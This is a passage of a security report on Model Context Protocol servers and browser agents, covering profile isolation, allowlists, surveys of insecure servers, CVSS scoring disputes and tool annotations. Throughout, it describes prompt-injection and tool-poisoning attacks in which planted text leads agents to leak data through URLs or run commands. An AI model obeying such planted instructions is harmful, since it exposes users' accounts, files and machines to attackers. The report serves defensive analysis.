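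An experimental option in Google's server, off by default, lets the inspected page offer its own tools to the agent. This is useful to developers testing their own sites. On a stranger's site, it would create a new form of tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes the tool descriptions without the user installing anything.

### Clean profiles, site lists and confirmation

Users have three main ways to limit a browser agent. None covers all the routes by which an attack can do harm.

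| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated profile | Use of logins from earlier sessions | Logins made or loaded during the session, internal sites without a login, private data from other servers |
| Site allowlist | Accidental visits to other sites | Redirects, and hostile text or public replies on permitted sites |
| Confirmation before purchases or messages | Unwanted actions that the host recognizes and the user notices | Leaks through web addresses, and actions that a script performs |

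A browser profile is the folder in which a browser keeps its cookies and other saved data. Playwright's *Profile & State* explains that the server keeps logins between sessions by default, with a separate profile for each project folder. In isolated mode, every session starts empty and leaves nothing on the disk. Google's server has a similar mode, but by default all copies of the server share one profile. If a user logs in to a shop during one task, an agent working on an unrelated project may still be logged in there a month later.

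Isolated mode protects against an injection only while the session is logged out. Playwright lets users load a file of saved logins into an isolated session, which makes testing easier but restores the risk. A test account with invented data is better when a task requires a login.

Connecting the agent to the user's everyday browser is the opposite extreme. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) introduced this for developers who want help with a page behind a login. The feature is off by default, and Chrome asks for permission at every connection and displays a banner while the agent is in control. Once the user approves a connection, the server can reach every open window of the connected profile, including any the user has forgotten about.

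An older way to connect uses a debugging port, and Google warns that any program on the machine can then control the browser. Chrome requires a separate profile for this method, so the user's normal logins aren't exposed.

Allowlists offer limited protection. Playwright permits all sites by default, and setting an allowlist does not stop a permitted site from redirecting the browser to one that isn't listed. If a permitted site forwards visitors to any address they supply, an attacker can use it to get past the list. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service in much the same way. A network proxy outside the browser can enforce the list more reliably, because redirected requests have to pass through it too. But if the list includes GitHub or a large forum, strangers can still plant instructions on pages there and read what the agent posts in response.

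Confirmation works best for actions with a clear meaning, such as sending an email through a mail tool. A browser has no separate tool for purchases. The agent uses the same click tool for "Next page" and "Pay now", so the host has to work out from the page which clicks need confirmation. It can get this wrong, and a hostile page can label its buttons misleadingly. Asking before every click would avoid the problem, but a single booking may take forty clicks, which would soon cause confirmation fatigue.

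OpenAI also applies confirmation to outgoing data. Blockchain.News describes a check called Safe Url in ChatGPT and OpenAI's Atlas browser. If the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the check either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request. An MCP host could check the addresses an agent opens in the same way, but it would have difficulty catching Radware's trick of spelling out a secret one letter at a time, because no single address contains the secret.

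### Logins, local network, scripts and uploads

The browser profile makes the largest difference to severity. With a clean profile and no other servers in the session, a successful injection wastes the user's time or gives them a false answer, but has little to steal. With a logged-in profile, the damage depends on the most powerful account in it. A login to a company's cloud console or payroll system is worse than many logins to news sites, and a user can log out of that service before starting the agent.

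A browser with a clean profile can still reach the local network. Many offices have internal pages that require no login because only people in the building can open them, and home routers have a settings page. A browser on the user's laptop can read these pages and then send what it found to an outside site by including it in a URL. On a rented cloud machine, the same access can expose the machine's role credentials, as with the MarkItDown converter. Running the browser in a container with no route to internal addresses blocks this access, whatever the model does.

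The ability to run scripts makes an injection harder to notice. A script in a logged-in page can do whatever the site's own code can, such as sending a request to change the account's email address without opening the settings page. The approval prompt shows program code, which many users cannot judge. Google's server has a reduced mode with three tools, but one of them runs scripts, so this mode is not much less powerful. The server's tools for installing browser extensions are off by default and should stay off outside development work, because an extension can remain active after the conversation ends.

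An agent can upload local files to a website through the browser even without a filesystem server. By default, Playwright only allows uploads from workspace folders, which protects login keys in the home directory but not passwords in the project's settings files. A user who doesn't need uploads can give the server an empty folder as its workspace.

An outdated browser is also a risk, because an agent may open pages a careful person would avoid. Kumari reports that Anthropic's model also built an attack on Chrome for macOS that started Calculator as soon as a page loaded. Google had patched the reported Chrome flaws by version 156. In an older browser, such a page could take control of the machine even if the agent followed none of the page's instructions.

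## What surveys of thousands of servers found in 2026

In 2026, several groups examined MCP servers in bulk. The attacks described so far do not show how common such faults are, because researchers chose the targets, often popular servers where they expected to find faults. The bulk surveys' headline figures for insecure servers range from about 3% to over 90%, largely because the groups counted different things.

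### Servers that do not check who is calling

An MCP server that holds a user's access token may carry out any tool call that reaches it, whoever sent it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. Suppose a user connects a Slack server and approves its access once. If the server saves that approval without recording which program it was for, a second program that can reach the server can post messages as the user. The second program doesn't need the token or a language model, and Slack receives only a valid credential. The researchers found community servers for Slack and for Amazon's billing data that worked this way.

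In March 2026 they published an analysis of 6,137 servers, written in Python or JavaScript, from two existing collections. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, worked in three stages:

1. It found the point where an incoming tool call starts to run the server's code.
2. It followed the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or starting a program, and looked for an authorization check along the way.
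3. If there was a check but the code did not show whether it applied to every call, the program started the server and called the tool to see whether it refused.

The program classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some never checked authorization, while others checked once and saved the result, or checked in a way that did not reliably cover each call. In the researchers' own validation, the program detected over 90% of authorization logic with a false-positive rate below 5%.

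An attacker can exploit a server labeled "insecure" only if they can reach it, and strangers normally cannot reach one that runs as a private process. The researchers tested private and network servers through a proxy that gave them all the same interface, so the test did not show who could reach them in normal use. The 46.4% is therefore the share of servers whose own code would not stop an unwanted caller, which is larger than the share an attacker could exploit.

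A smaller review by the same group gives some idea of the difference. Among 87 widely used MCP projects, it found eight (about 9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The count leaves out problems with less serious consequences. Two of the eight already had CVE numbers.

### Does the risk depend on the type of server?

Huang and colleagues single out developer tools as particularly concerning because 52% of them were insecure. However, developer tools were close to average for the servers in the category breakdown, which covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers and in which about 53% were insecure. The overall rate of 46.4% has a different base, so it is not directly comparable.

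| Category | Servers in the breakdown (approximate) | Insecure | No check at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 3,570 | 52.0% | 25.1% |
| API and integration | 330 | 54.7% | 18.3% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 290 | 53.4% | 17.6% |
| Web scraping and search | 290 | 55.0% | 29.4% |
| Databases and storage | 200 | 46.9% | 9.2% |
| Analytics and monitoring | 90 | 62.2% | 18.9% |
| Cloud and infrastructure | 70 | 45.7% | 14.3% |

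A server's category is a poor guide to whether it checks its callers. The highest and lowest shares of insecure servers come from the two smallest categories in the table, where chance affects the results most. Database servers rarely had no check at all, but many had one that did not cover every call.

A server's category matters more for what an unwanted caller can do. Insecure database servers mostly gave access to stored data, while API and web-scraping servers mostly let a caller make network requests. Developer tools often combined several powerful abilities, so one missing check could have many consequences. One community Git server passed a caller's arguments to Git, which has settings that can start other programs. Some other servers let a caller take screenshots and control the browser or the mouse and keyboard.

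These categories are too broad to rank the server types in this report. About two-thirds of the whole sample are "developer tools", a label that could cover Git, code-hosting and browser-debugging servers, and email has no category of its own.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, looked at individual tools instead. They chose 100 popular servers on GitHub, connected to each one and collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools. A language model sorted the tools by function, and the researchers reviewed the result:

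| Main function of the tool | Share of 1,856 tools |
|---|---|
| Operating a platform | 44.4% |
| Processing content | 22.4% |
| Web access | 14.8% |
| Database access | 7.1% |
| File access | 6.1% |
| Running terminal commands | 5.0% |

The sensitive functions were spread across servers built for different purposes. A user can't assume, for example, that only a filesystem server will touch files, and needs to check each server's tool list. The shares are of tools on popular servers only, so a server with fifty tools counts fifty times as much as a server with one.

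Tool lists often contain little information about risk. About 65% of the descriptions covered only what the tool does, and 7% mentioned a security restriction. Only 325 tools had annotations, so a host that used annotations to decide when to ask for approval would have had none for more than four-fifths of these tools.

Shi and colleagues propose adding security guidance to the descriptions and having the model review each call before making it. In their tests with 792 malicious prompts, 0.13% of attacks succeeded. This could help against planted instructions, but it doesn't address caller identity confusion, because an attacker who calls a server directly can ignore the descriptions.

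### Servers open to the internet

A missing check matters most when anyone can connect to the server. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed services, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 (*MCP Servers on the Internet*). Of these, 687 advertised functions such as running commands or controlling remote systems. The largest category, with 1,776 services, covered data, including direct database queries.

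Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested running servers for *Exposed by Design*. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including MCP registries and public records of website certificates. Four scans in July confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them, then verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand, including SQL injection and SSRF. When the paper appeared, 19 of the vulnerabilities were public and the other 49 were still under embargo to give maintainers time to fix them.

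The paper found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in to one service and authorize another program to act there with a limited token. Servers without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed password. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla excluded servers that refused the test requests, which probably removed many of the best-protected ones, so the 91.8% figure cannot be applied to all internet-facing servers.

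Two other figures in the paper need checking. Padilla reports 687 unprotected tools for running commands, the same number as the system-control services Censys had counted in April. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure is for tools and the other is for services. Padilla also gives a total of about 21,000 exposed servers, citing a Censys search from 1 May, but Censys had reported 12,520 three days earlier.

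Of the 464 servers found in the third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to experiments, test deployments and developers' laptops going offline. A short-lived server gives attackers less time, but the same faulty code may return at another address before anyone can warn the owner. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical had disappeared after the three days.

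### Why the alarming counts disagree

Published vulnerabilities make MCP look especially dangerous. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE database for entries disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. It discarded most of the 119 results because "MCP" also abbreviates unrelated technical terms. Of the 24 vulnerabilities that remained, 14 were labelled critical and seven high, together 87.5%.

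This percentage describes reported flaws, not a typical server. Researchers have more reason to look for serious flaws and request CVE numbers for them, and servers without known flaws don't get CVE numbers. Only 11 of the 24 flaws were in servers. The others were in clients or toolkits for building MCP software. Three of the flaws labelled critical are in the reference Git server, and other bodies dispute their severity. He and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small and depends on disclosure.

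What a survey includes also affects its result. In February 2026, Shi and colleagues searched the National Vulnerability Database, which draws on the same CVE records. From 116 entries, they selected 35 flaws in open-source servers, more than three times as many server flaws as He and colleagues did. Adding 18 from GitHub issues brought the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. About 81% were "taint-style", meaning that unchecked input reaches a sensitive operation, as in SQL injection, path traversal or SSRF.

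The security company Rapid7 examined what working servers could do and reached a much less alarming conclusion. Arbitrary code execution was the least common ability, and most servers were low-risk individually. The company's summary gives no sample size or percentages, but other counts support the claim. Running terminal commands was also the rarest function in the study by Shi and colleagues, and system-control services made up about 5.5% of Censys's total.

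Rapid7's finding is compatible with the many severe CVEs because counts of abilities only include what developers meant to offer, while a vulnerability can add an ability that nobody intended. The reference Git server had no tool for running arbitrary programs, but Cyata was able to run one by combining it with a filesystem server. Rapid7 also warns about combinations, such as a tool that fetches web content and one that writes files. A tool that runs commands is not an exploit if only authorized users can call it. Even a rare ability can leave hundreds of machines exposed, as with the 687 services Censys found.

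Automated searches for flaws produce many false alarms. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI-supported search of more than 19,000 server repositories, in which only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. From this, Trend Micro estimates that between 600 and 1,650 repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain an exploitable vulnerability.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often a simpler scanner, which searches code for suspicious patterns, raises false alarms. The scanner examined 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. The share varied widely by type of flaw. Only seven of 42 suspected command injections were real, because searching for patterns can detect that a server runs commands but usually not whether an attacker's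 input reaches them. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

The correction depends on one person's judgement, and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository. The result still falls within Trend Micro's range, although the two studies used different definitions. BlueRock found that 36.7% of servers were potentially vulnerable to SSRF alone, a much higher rate than in either study. Akamai published flaws in only three of about 300 official servers.

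The most common high-severity problem Kraishan found, affecting about 6.8% of servers after correction, was a server open to the network without a login or to requests from any website. This is much lower than the 46.4% Huang and colleagues reported, mainly because Kraishan counted code that opens the server to outsiders rather than every server that fails to check its callers.

The studies also differ on how common tool poisoning is. Kraishan's scanner found no openly hostile tool descriptions, whereas Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414 servers. Padilla's category also covers tools whose definitions change during a session, and Padilla has not measured how many automated findings are false. Kraishan's scanner would miss disguised instructions. Demonstrations of tool poisoning may therefore exaggerate how often it occurs in public servers, but Kraishan's result doesn't rule it out.

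None of these code searches measures the risk from planted instructions when a server works correctly, as in the Pacman attack on GitHub. A low rate of programming flaws is therefore little evidence that an agent can safely read mail or public issues.

### Servers that change under the same name

A scan also describes a server only at one moment, and Kraishan's main finding is that many servers change afterwards. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, with 72,606 published version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same.

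Most silent changes were harmless-looking edits to server descriptions, which 3,242 servers had rewritten. More importantly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved a remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were ordinary moves to a new cloud provider, but such a move could also mean that somebody has taken over the publisher's account and redirected users to another machine. The two cases look the same in the registry data, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server.

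The registry also does not record tool definitions, so a developer can change what a tool does while its entry stays the same. Even a complete record of definitions would not have revealed the line of code added to postmark-mcp. Users can at least pin a local package to a specific version, but the provider of a remote server can replace its code at any time.

Of the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure appears to count from when a server was first published, and most users install it later. Early changes are also the least surprising, since developers often correct mistakes soon after publishing.

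Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan doesn't claim that the changes caused the flaws and suggests that both come from careless development. Frequent changes may still be a useful warning sign for a user who cannot read the code.

Popularity is a weak indicator of a server's security. In Kraishan's data, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a high-severity finding, compared with 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but there was no steady trend in between. Huang and colleagues classified 65% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars as insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 or fewer. This result doesn't support choosing a server by its stars, but the first group contained only about 66 servers, too few to prove that popular servers are less secure.

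Kraishan recommends recording tool definitions in the registry and requiring users to consent again when a server moves to another host. Even without the registry, developers can make their clients save each server's host and a checksum of its package (a short code calculated from its contents) at first use, then warn the user if either changes. Many legitimate updates would also trigger this warning, so users could start approving changes without checking them.

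### What the July 2026 revision changes

The protocol revision of 28 July 2026 affects how a server can recognize its callers. Under earlier versions, a client first sent an "initialize" request, and the server could then track the connection as a session. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the revision drops both this opening exchange and the header that identified the session. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request is now self-describing, so any copy of a server can answer it without a record of earlier requests.

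This complicates a fix that Huang and colleagues proposed in March, in which servers would tie the user's token and the caller's identity to a session when it opens, then check each tool call against that session. Under the new revision, the developer has to verify a credential with each request instead. That can be just as safe, and it removes the temptation to check once and trust every later request. But a developer who deletes the old session code during migration may also delete the only caller check. Hyrax's *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026) advises companies with remote servers to audit their authentication and review incoming code changes carefully.

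The revision also tightens the rules for logging in. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains why MCP needs this more than most software. With OAuth, an authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. Many apps have traditionally used one authorization server, but an MCP host may connect to many MCP servers that each rely on a different one. If the host confuses these authorization servers, it can send a credential to the wrong party. A malicious MCP server could try to cause this confusion.

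Three of the new rules reduce this risk or help authorization servers check clients:

- An authorization server can include its own identity in its response. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the body to which Anthropic donated the protocol, clients must now validate this identity whenever it is present. A client can then notice that the response came from a different server than the one it had asked.
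- Clients must store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again, as the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies.
- When a client registers automatically, it must declare whether it is a web application or a program installed on a device. The authorization server can then apply suitable checks to each.

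Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, presents the stricter rules as a response to confused-deputy failures and to "audience confusion", in which a server accepts a token meant for a different server. But *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that tokens bound to one server predate the July revision, although companies often cite them as part of it. So a company that had not adopted them by July was already behind.

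These rules mainly protect credentials during login and don't add a login to a server that has none. Padilla notes that the specification treats OAuth as optional. Developers still decide whether their server requires a login, which tools each caller may use and whether an earlier approval covers a new caller. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute caller identity confusion to server developers rather than a flaw in the specification, though they acknowledge that the specification doesn't define the scope of an approval.

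Safer defaults would help developers who never consider these questions. Padilla recommends that the official toolkits turn on OAuth for network servers unless a developer disables it. Kraishan recommends that servers accept connections only from their own machine by default. Playwright MCP already did this, but the DNS rebinding attack still reached it through the user's browser. A local server therefore also has to check where requests come from.

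The revision also deprecates roots, which lets a host replace the user's list of allowed directories for a filesystem server. According to noze, developers have twelve months to move away from the feature, so some hosts and servers may keep using it well into 2027.

The new rules will probably take time to reach existing servers. In April, 89.4% of the exposed services that Censys found reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, even though a newer one had been available since November. Some of them may support several versions and have reported the one the scanner requested. But a server will keep its old login code until its owner updates it, and many of the servers in these surveys were experiments that their owners may no longer maintain.

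## How severity is judged for each type of server

A CVE survey by He and colleagues labels the three flaws in the reference Git server critical, but GitHub rates them medium. Such disagreements are common because several organizations can score the same flaw, and each has to decide what counts as the server, how much harm an attack does and what the user must do for it to work.

GitHub published the first scores for the flaws in the reference servers. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) sometimes adds its own score, and companies that run vulnerability databases may add theirs. In both current versions of CVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical.

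### Reading one vector in full

Behind every CVSS score is a vector, a line of abbreviations that records the scorer's choices. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) shows the vector GitHub chose for the symbolic-link flaw in the reference filesystem server, with a score of 7.3. After the version number, 4.0, the vector has eleven parts, each with an abbreviation for what it rates and a letter for the choice:

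| Part | What it rates | GitHub's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be elsewhere |
| AC:L | Attack complexity | Low: there is no special defence to defeat |
| AT:P | Attack requirements | Present: the attack needs a condition that not every installation meets |
| PR:N | Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account |
| UI:P | User interaction | Passive: the user only does something ordinary |
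| VC:N, VI:N | Loss of confidentiality and integrity in the vulnerable system | None |
| VA:H | Loss of availability in the vulnerable system | High |
| SC:H, SI:H, SA:H | The same three losses in other systems | High |

The "vulnerable system" is the component with the flaw. GitHub evidently treated the server program as that component and the user's disk as another system, so it assigned the stolen and altered files to the last row. That is defensible because the program has no secrets of its own. Another scorer could reasonably count the files as part of the server's system, because the faulty check was meant to protect them.

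The first five choices fit an attacker who sends the victim an archive that already contains a symbolic link, but not Beber's demonstration, which used an account on the victim's machine.

The rating of high availability loss is harder to explain, because the flaw lets an attacker read and write files but does not obviously stop the server. Yet this rating appears to make the flaw high rather than medium severity. GitHub's vector for CVE-2025-68143, one of the Git flaws, differs only in having no attack requirement and no loss of availability in the server, and it scores 6.5, which is medium. An attack requirement can only lower a score, so the filesystem flaw's higher score must come from its availability rating.

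Beber scored the flaw 8.4 in a post that Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site, reproduces without a vector. Wiz, a cloud security company, repeats the 8.4 and credits NVD, although NVD's page shows only GitHub's 7.3. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53109 @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* (2025) adds a version 3.1 vector with high complexity and only low losses, which gives a score of 4.2 under the standard formula. Strobes, another vulnerability database, displays 0.0 and "low severity". This is probably a missing value, since a true 0.0 would mean the flaw did no harm, but software that sorts flaws by score would still rank it last.

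### How the Git flaws became medium, high and critical

NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* list GitHub's scores for the three Git flaws. GitLab and NVD scored the same flaws under CVSS version 3.1.

| Flaw | GitHub, version 4.0 | GitLab, version 3.1 | NVD, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, new repositories in any directory | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 8.8, high |
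| CVE-2025-68144, argument injection | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 7.1, high |
| CVE-2025-68145, unchecked repository path | 6.4, medium | 8.1, high | 9.1, critical |

The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum Hacker News, added to the confusion by swapping the scores of the second and third flaws.

The full point between GitLab's and NVD's scores for CVE-2025-68145 comes from one choice. GitLab assumes that a user has to do something for the attack to work. NVD assumes the user does not, according to the copy of its data in GCVE (2025). Version 3.1 has a formula, so the effect is easy to follow. For flaws like this one, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

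- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × a number for user interaction. That number is 0.85 if the attack needs no interaction and 0.62 if it does, which gives 3.89 or 2.84.
- Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18, where each 0.44 represents a high loss, one of confidentiality and one of integrity.

NVD's total is 9.07, which rounds up to 9.1, and GitLab's is 8.02, which rounds up to 8.1. GitLab's assumption fits the attack Cyata described, in which a user asks an agent to read something containing hidden instructions. NVD's assumption would fit an agent that starts work without a user, or a Git server that strangers can call directly. Even on NVD's assumption, only one of the three flaws is critical, so its scores do not support He and colleagues' label for the other two.

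The larger gap is between the two versions of CVSS. Version 4.0's more granular method explains only part of this gap, though Cyata attributes the gap to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). CVE-2025-53107, a shell injection flaw in an unrelated Git server, scores 7.7 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.1, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) shows. The version 4.0 scorer assigned the losses from that flaw to the server. For the reference Git server, GitHub assigned every loss to other systems, which version 4.0 weighs less heavily. The score therefore depends as much on where the scorer draws the line between the server and the user's computer as on the version of CVSS.

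The severity of CVE-2025-68143 remains unsettled. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1621*, a Python advisory from July 2026, still scores it 6.5. Users also need a newer release than the one that fixed it in December, because GitLab lists another path traversal flaw in the Git server, scored 8.1 and fixed in version 2026.1.14.

### Severity is not urgency

CVSS rates how severe a flaw is. CISA publishes a short assessment of whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. The EPSS model estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within thirty days.

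These systems rank two of the reference servers' flaws in the opposite order from GitHub. The symbolic-link flaw has the higher severity score, but CISA judged that attacks on it could not be automated, according to GCVE's records, and the EPSS estimate for it was about 0.8% in October 2026. CISA judged that attacks on the Git server's unchecked path could be automated, and the EPSS estimate for that flaw was 7.0% the same month, higher than for 94% of the flaws EPSS covers. Someone who has time to update only one server should probably choose the Git server, despite its "medium" label. Both estimates apply to the unpatched versions, and CISA had recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them.

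### A browser at 7.2 and a database at 10.0

VulnCheck scored the DNS rebinding flaw in Playwright MCP at 7.2 under CVSS 4.0. It rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as low, both in the server and in other systems, and the loss of availability in the server as high. These ratings suit a browser with an empty profile, but the low ones are hard to defend for a browser logged in to a company's administration page.

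An attack on the Apache Pinot server, which received a severity score of 10.0, required no user action, whereas a Playwright user had to visit the attacker's page. The Pinot attack was easier, but the scores are a poor guide to how much a victim could lose. A Pinot database might contain only anonymous page-view counts, while a logged-in browser might give an attacker access to the company's payroll.

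These scores also don't rank the server types. The 10.0 is for a missing login in one product, a flaw that a carefully configured database server doesn't have.

### Attacks without a score

A CVSS score applies to a flaw in a particular component. The attack on GitHub's MCP server through the Pacman repository and the attacks through Supabase and Atlassian tickets all used working software, so none of them had a score to compare with those above. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner called the GitHub attack critical without a CVSS vector, and GitLost received no CVE number either. A company that checks its MCP servers against a vulnerability database would find no warning about any of these attacks.

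Prompt injection can get a CVE number when one company controls the whole product. EchoLeak has one, probably because Microsoft ran the assistant, the mail search and the page that loaded the image, and could repair the combination itself. No single developer can repair a combination that an MCP user has assembled.

Scoring servers one at a time also understates the risk of using them together, as Cyata showed by combining the Git and filesystem servers. An analyst may score a chain of flaws as one attack, but there was no flaw in the filesystem server to include in the chain.

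### The case for environmental metrics

A defender of CVSS would object that these criticisms misuse the base score, which rates a flaw under general assumptions. CVSS has separate environmental metrics for the place where the software runs. Organizations can use them to change any of the base metric values to match their own installation and to give more weight to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

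The severity of the unchecked path in the Git server can change greatly with how the server is deployed. If a company runs it in a container with read-only access to a few repositories of little value, an attacker can alter nothing and learn little. The loss of confidentiality is then low and there is no loss of integrity, so GitLab's score of 8.1 falls to 4.3. Another company might run the same version beside a filesystem server with access to its developers' home directories, and could rate every loss as high.

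Environmental metrics adjust a published score for a particular installation, but someone has to set them. GCVE's copy of the record for this flaw correctly lists every one as "not defined", because a public database cannot describe each user's machine. A company's security team can fill in the values, but a programmer who pasted a server's configuration into an editor's settings is unlikely to, and the values would change whenever that programmer connected another server.

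Environmental metrics also adjust the score of an existing flaw, so they can't be applied to the Pacman attack, in which the software worked and the danger came from the environment.

### Is launching a local command a vulnerability?

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether one behaviour of the official MCP toolkits deserved a severity rating. To start a local server, the toolkit runs a command from the host's settings. The host and server then communicate through STDIO, the standard input and output channels that operating systems give every program. The toolkit does not check beforehand that the command starts an MCP server. If the command starts something else, the host receives an error, but only after the command has run.

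OX Security found that GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users add their own MCP servers, ran any command a user entered on the machine hosting it, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces the behaviour to Anthropic's toolkits in every language and calls it a critical, systemic vulnerability. OX counts more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, and says it ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

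Anthropic replied that it did not consider this "a valid security vulnerability", because changing the settings file requires the user's explicit permission. Microsoft and LangChain, whose adapter GPT Researcher used, also called the behaviour expected, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, and left developers responsible for securing the code.

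Outside commentators disagreed about the severity. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed a shocking gap in basic AI infrastructure. The security company ARMO argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, which can also run code. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* relays this argument and calls it technically sound but irrelevant in practice, because so many projects made the same mistake.

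Identifying who supplies the command resolves much of the dispute. A user who types one into their own settings could have run it anyway, so the toolkit gives them no new power. A web application that accepts the command from a visitor lets a stranger control its machine, which is a serious vulnerability in that application. Most of the products in OX's table are web applications of this kind.

Code editors fall in between, because an agent may write the command after reading a hostile page. Anthropic's reply depends on the user getting a chance to refuse, but OX found that the editor Windsurf applied the agent's change to the settings and immediately ran the new command without giving the user that chance. The other editors OX tested, including Cursor and Visual Studio Code, needed some action by the user. The permission Anthropic described therefore depends on the host.

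OX's totals measure how widely the toolkits have spread, and many of those installations run only commands that their owners chose. Its case for changing the toolkits is stronger than those totals, because a safer default would protect projects whose developers never considered the problem. OX proposes that the toolkits accept only commands from a fixed list or a declared manifest. A list of permitted commands would not be enough, since OX's own table describes an attacker getting past such a list in a product called Upsonic through the arguments of a permitted package installer.

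Entries for individual products are more useful for grading severity than one rating for the whole protocol. OX labels nine of its ten entries critical and one high, and lists three as patched. Two entries share a CVE number, presumably by mistake, so each number is worth checking before use.

### The lethal trifecta as a rule for whole sessions

Willison's trifecta can be used to test a whole session. The user lists every tool the agent can call, including those built into the host, and notes which ones read private data, bring in untrusted content or can send data out. If the list covers all three capabilities, the session fails and the user removes at least one of them. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers similarly described risk in March 2026 as a property of the session, not of any single server. Their example is an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server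 and a tool for running code.

They also quote a reader who suggested a rule that applies while the agent runs. Once a tool has returned untrusted content, the host treats the session as tainted and either blocks any action that could send data out or asks the user first. This is less restrictive than removing a server, because the agent can still send messages before it reads untrusted content.

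The incidents in the earlier sections show where the test works.

| Incident | Does the trifecta give a warning? |
|---|---|
| Pacman attack on GitHub's server | Yes, from one server |
| Supabase support ticket | Yes, from one server |
| Slack link previews | Only if the user realizes that a post in a private channel can reach an outside website |
| Git and filesystem servers running code | Not necessarily, since the attack needs no way to send data out |
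| Deletion of bookings or database records | No, since nothing leaves |
| Asana's mixing of customers' data | No, since there was no hostile text |
| postmark-mcp | No, since the publisher's code did the copying |

The test is good at predicting theft through planted instructions, the kind of attack that CVSS most often misses. It works only if the list of channels that can send data out is complete, and attackers have repeatedly found channels that developers overlooked, such as images and link previews. It also gives the same result for an agent that could leak a shopping list and one that could leak a company's passwords. Many useful sessions fail the test, so a user who has to keep all three parts still needs a way to compare how severe the risks are.

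### Tool annotations

A host could check for the trifecta automatically if each tool had reliable labels. Since March 2025, the protocol has let servers attach four hints to a tool. If the developer omits a hint, it defaults to the more dangerous value.

| Hint | Question | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
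| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The first three mainly help a host decide whether to ask the user before a call. The fourth also matters after the call, because a tool that reaches outside systems may return hostile text.

A dishonest server can annotate a file-deleting tool as read-only. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

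Accurate labels would not have stopped the Pacman attack either. Reading an issue or a private file is read-only, and opening a pull request adds something without destroying anything. A host that asked for approval only before destructive calls would have allowed every step without asking. No hint marks private data, and `openWorldHint` covers both receiving text from strangers and sending text to them, so the four hints cannot represent the trifecta.

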